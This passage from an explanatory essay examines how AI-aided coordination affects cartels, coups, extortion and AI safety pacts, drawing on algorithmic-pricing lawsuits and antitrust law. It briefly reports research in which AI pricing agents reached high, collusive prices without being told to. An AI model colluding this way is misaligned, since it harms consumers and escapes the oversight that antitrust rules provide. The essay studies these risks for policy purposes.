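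The landlord Greystar accepted stricter terms. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, 2026) bars it from using pricing software that relies on other owners' confidential data, whether to set rents or to train the software. Greystar also may not use commercial software that rewards it for accepting the recommended rent. It can still use any RealPage product that complies with RealPage's own settlement.

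A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* says the RealPage settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords they can mostly carry on as usual. The critic wanted tougher terms and the firm writes for landlords, yet both expect the settlement to change little. RealPage still faces other cases, including one by New Jersey that a judge allowed to continue in May 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*).

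Two federal appeals courts have reached different results in cases about Cendyn's hotel pricing software. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas casino hotels. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, the Atlantic City plaintiffs allege that each hotel supplied current, confidential prices and occupancy figures and accepted about 90% of the recommended rates. They also allege that rates rose together even as occupancy fell, and that the software scored hotels on how often they overrode its recommendations.

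The Third Circuit found this enough to suggest an agreement, even though the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. It held that customers needn't explain how the software works before they have seen the evidence, but stressed that using a pricing algorithm isn't illegal in itself. Mondaq attributes the different outcomes to different allegations, while Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) think the two courts may disagree about the law. The Supreme Court declined to review the Las Vegas case.

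### Which groups gain most

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones when each of their members has a lot to gain. Suppose a cartel of ten firms costs ten million households $10 a year each. Each firm gains $10 million, so it is willing to spend $200,000 on lawyers and meetings. Fighting the cartel would take each household time worth $50, so none of them does it.

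Krier would reply that AI helps the households more because cost had kept them from organising. If AI cuts everyone's cost of organising by 99%, each firm saves $198,000 on a cartel it would have joined anyway. A household's cost falls from $50 to 50 cents, well below the $10 it could save by organising.

The reply is convincing about costs, but a household that stays out can still free ride on the others' success. American class actions largely avoid this problem by including everyone affected who doesn't opt out, and the lawyers usually take their fee from the proceeds. Renters across the country could therefore get a settlement without organising first.

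Easier coordination also makes new cartels possible. Several hundred small landlords could never meet in a hotel room to collude, as ten executives could, but shared software might now connect them. AI could therefore help medium-sized groups of sellers about as much as it helps their customers.

AI delegates could help customers find a cheaper seller faster, which would make it more tempting to undercut a cartel. But *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 paper by Affonso on how platforms and sellers can separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement.

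### Coups

People who plan a coup need soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse or inform on the others. If each participant has an independent 2% chance of informing, a plot with five participants stays secret about 90% of the time, one with 50 about 36%, and one with 200 about 2%.

Most people also don't want to join a plot that fails, so they want to know how many others will take part. The two developers who would each pause if the other did face a similar problem. A confidential mediator that helped the developers could also help plotters, so anyone who runs one has to decide which requests it will refuse.

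AI could also reduce the number of people a coup requires. If software did the work of 45 people in the 50-person plot, only five people could refuse or inform, and the chance of the plot staying secret would rise from 36% to 90%. This danger comes from automation rather than easier bargaining, so restricting AI mediators wouldn't remove it. Governments would need to keep people in important military and administrative roles, or ensure that AI systems in those roles refuse unlawful orders.

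Plotters would still find it hard to trust each other. A general who promises a colonel a ministry can break the promise after taking power, and the colonel can't sue. A deposit could guarantee a payment, but not a ministry or the colonel's safety. Opponents of a coup can also use AI to organise, and in a democracy they can do so openly and in advance.

### Designs that favour defence

Forethought is most concerned about collusion and coups when the tools are confidential, and it thinks such tools could also help crime rings. It also warns that automated agreements could make people more selfish if the agreements replace social ties that reward good behaviour.

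Forethought still supports "defense-favoured" coordination technology, which roughly means tools that help people protect themselves more than they help others exploit them. It argues that the benefits are very large and include helping the public organise against misuse. It also thinks someone will almost certainly build these tools anyway, perhaps with less care. Some tools also seem hard to misuse, such as software that looks for loopholes in constitutions and company charters, as long as everyone can use it. If only a few people had it, they could exploit the loopholes before anyone closed them.

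The argument that someone will build the tools anyway is weakest for the most dangerous ones. Forethought itself doubts that commercial incentives alone will get confidential monitoring adopted, and suggests philanthropic or government funding. Funders could therefore still strongly influence whether and how it develops.

Forethought also leaves a privacy dilemma unresolved. Software that introduces people with shared goals has to know what they want. Governments and companies can use that information for surveillance if too many people can see it, but keeping it entirely private means criminals can use the software to collude.

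Openness is a useful test for identifying harmful coalitions, because they usually have to hide from the people they harm, while helpful coalitions can often publish their terms and use the courts. The test is imperfect because dissidents under a dictatorship need secrecy and developers have legitimate trade secrets. In a safety pact, developers could publish the rules and the auditor's conclusions but keep the underlying records confidential.

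### Payment for stopping a nuisance

Cheap bargaining can also encourage people to create a nuisance so that someone will pay them to stop. Suppose a man could install a floodlight facing his neighbour's bedroom for £200. He has no use for the light, but it would do her £1,000 of harm. If a deal would cost £1,500 in legal fees, she won't pay him to remove it, so he has no reason to install it. If AI delegates can make the deal for £10, they might settle on £500, and he would make almost £300.

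Once the light is there, both are better off with the deal than without it, as Coase would expect. But he put it there only because he expected her to pay. Easy bargaining therefore created the problem that the deal solves, and the £200 spent on the light is wasted.

Suppose a man threatens to leave on a light that bothers a woman unless she pays him. His threat isn't very convincing if she is his only target, because he gains nothing by leaving the light on after she refuses. Someone who threatens thousands of people has more reason to carry out each threat, since doing so will persuade others to pay. AI could make such threats worthwhile even when each victim would pay only a few pounds.

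The neighbour could instruct her delegate never to pay for the removal of a deliberate nuisance. If everyone kept to this rule, nobody would install such lights. But once the light is shining into her bedroom, she would rather pay £500 than suffer £1,000 of harm. A law against such payments could help her refuse, but it would also punish people who were already victims.

A better solution is to give her a legal right to stop the light, so that he has nothing to sell. An arbitrator would sometimes have to distinguish extortion from ordinary conflicts, such as the one with the bar that earns £80 a year from outdoor music. One test is whether the person would do the same thing if nobody could pay him to stop. The bar would still play its music, but the man wouldn't install the floodlight. The test is harder to apply to a company that claims to be planning a project.

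Extortion could become a serious problem for AI safety agreements. Suppose leading developers offered $200 million to any company that paused a dangerous project. A smaller company could spend $20 million starting one it never meant to finish, just to collect the money. The leaders could pay only for projects that began before they announced the offer, but then a newcomer with a genuinely dangerous project would have no reason to stop. A government could prohibit the most dangerous projects instead, as Krier suggests.

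### Informers and illegal contracts

Courts won't enforce a price-fixing contract, so a cartel lasts only if its members have their own reasons not to cheat. Collateral could weaken this safeguard against cartels by giving them such a reason. In the ten-firm example where cheating is detected after three years, staying in the cartel is worth 73 and cheating is worth 100. If a cheating firm also lost a deposit of 31 when caught, cheating would be worth slightly less than staying. But the cartel would need someone to hold the deposits and a written rule for when a firm forfeits them, which would give prosecutors excellent evidence.

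Glad thinks software makes cartels easier to detect, because automated bids and changes to settings leave records. The US government also offers leniency to the first company that reports a cartel and meets its conditions. This policy has exposed more international cartels than any of its other criminal enforcement tools. Individuals can now earn rewards for information. The first, in January 2026, was $1 million for information that led to bid-rigging charges over online used-car auctions.

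A traditional cartel might involve only a few executives. Glad points out that engineers, data scientists and salespeople may all know about a cartel that uses software. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone does is about 5% with five executives and about 40% with fifty employees. As with coups, this safeguard weakens if AI replaces the employees.

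Informers can't help when nobody knows about the collusion. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without anyone asking them to, so there was no agreement to confess. Glad argues that people are responsible if they knowingly use a system to do what they couldn't lawfully do directly, but that principle doesn't cover a shopkeeper who only told an agent to maximise profit. Regulators could require large companies to test pricing agents in simulated markets before using them, much as Fish and colleagues did. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting data sharing and encouraging companies to use different algorithms.

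Public prices help customers, but they also help a cartel catch members who cheat. Publishing the terms of agreements between competitors would be safer than giving each of them live data about the others' businesses.

### The cost to safety pacts

Rules against cartels could also stop AI developers from agreeing to be careful. If leading developers paused training together, customers would wait longer for better products, and the developers might be able to charge more for their existing ones. A court might see the pause as an illegal limit on output.

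American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by their effects on competition. A safety pact is more likely to survive that second test, but it could still fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

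Even a small legal risk could prevent a useful pact. Suppose a pause is worth $50 million to each developer, but there is a 5% chance that a court will make each of them pay $2 billion in damages. The expected damages are $100 million each, twice what the pause is worth, so they don't sign. Approval from their own lawyers wouldn't protect them, because legal advice is no defence to a criminal antitrust charge, according to Glad.

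Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the pact to specific dangerous activities and letting new companies join on equal terms. They should not share prices, customer lists or release plans, and confidential monitoring would help them avoid doing so. But the pause itself would still restrict competition.

The Department of Justice can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge an agreement, although customers could still sue. Congress could give stronger protection by exempting certain safety agreements, or could impose the same safety rules on every developer so that they wouldn't need a pact. An exemption would have to be narrow enough that the leading developers couldn't use it to keep out competitors. It would also have to come soon enough to matter, since AI delegates might draft an agreement to pause in an afternoon but the developers could then wait months or years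 for permission to sign it.
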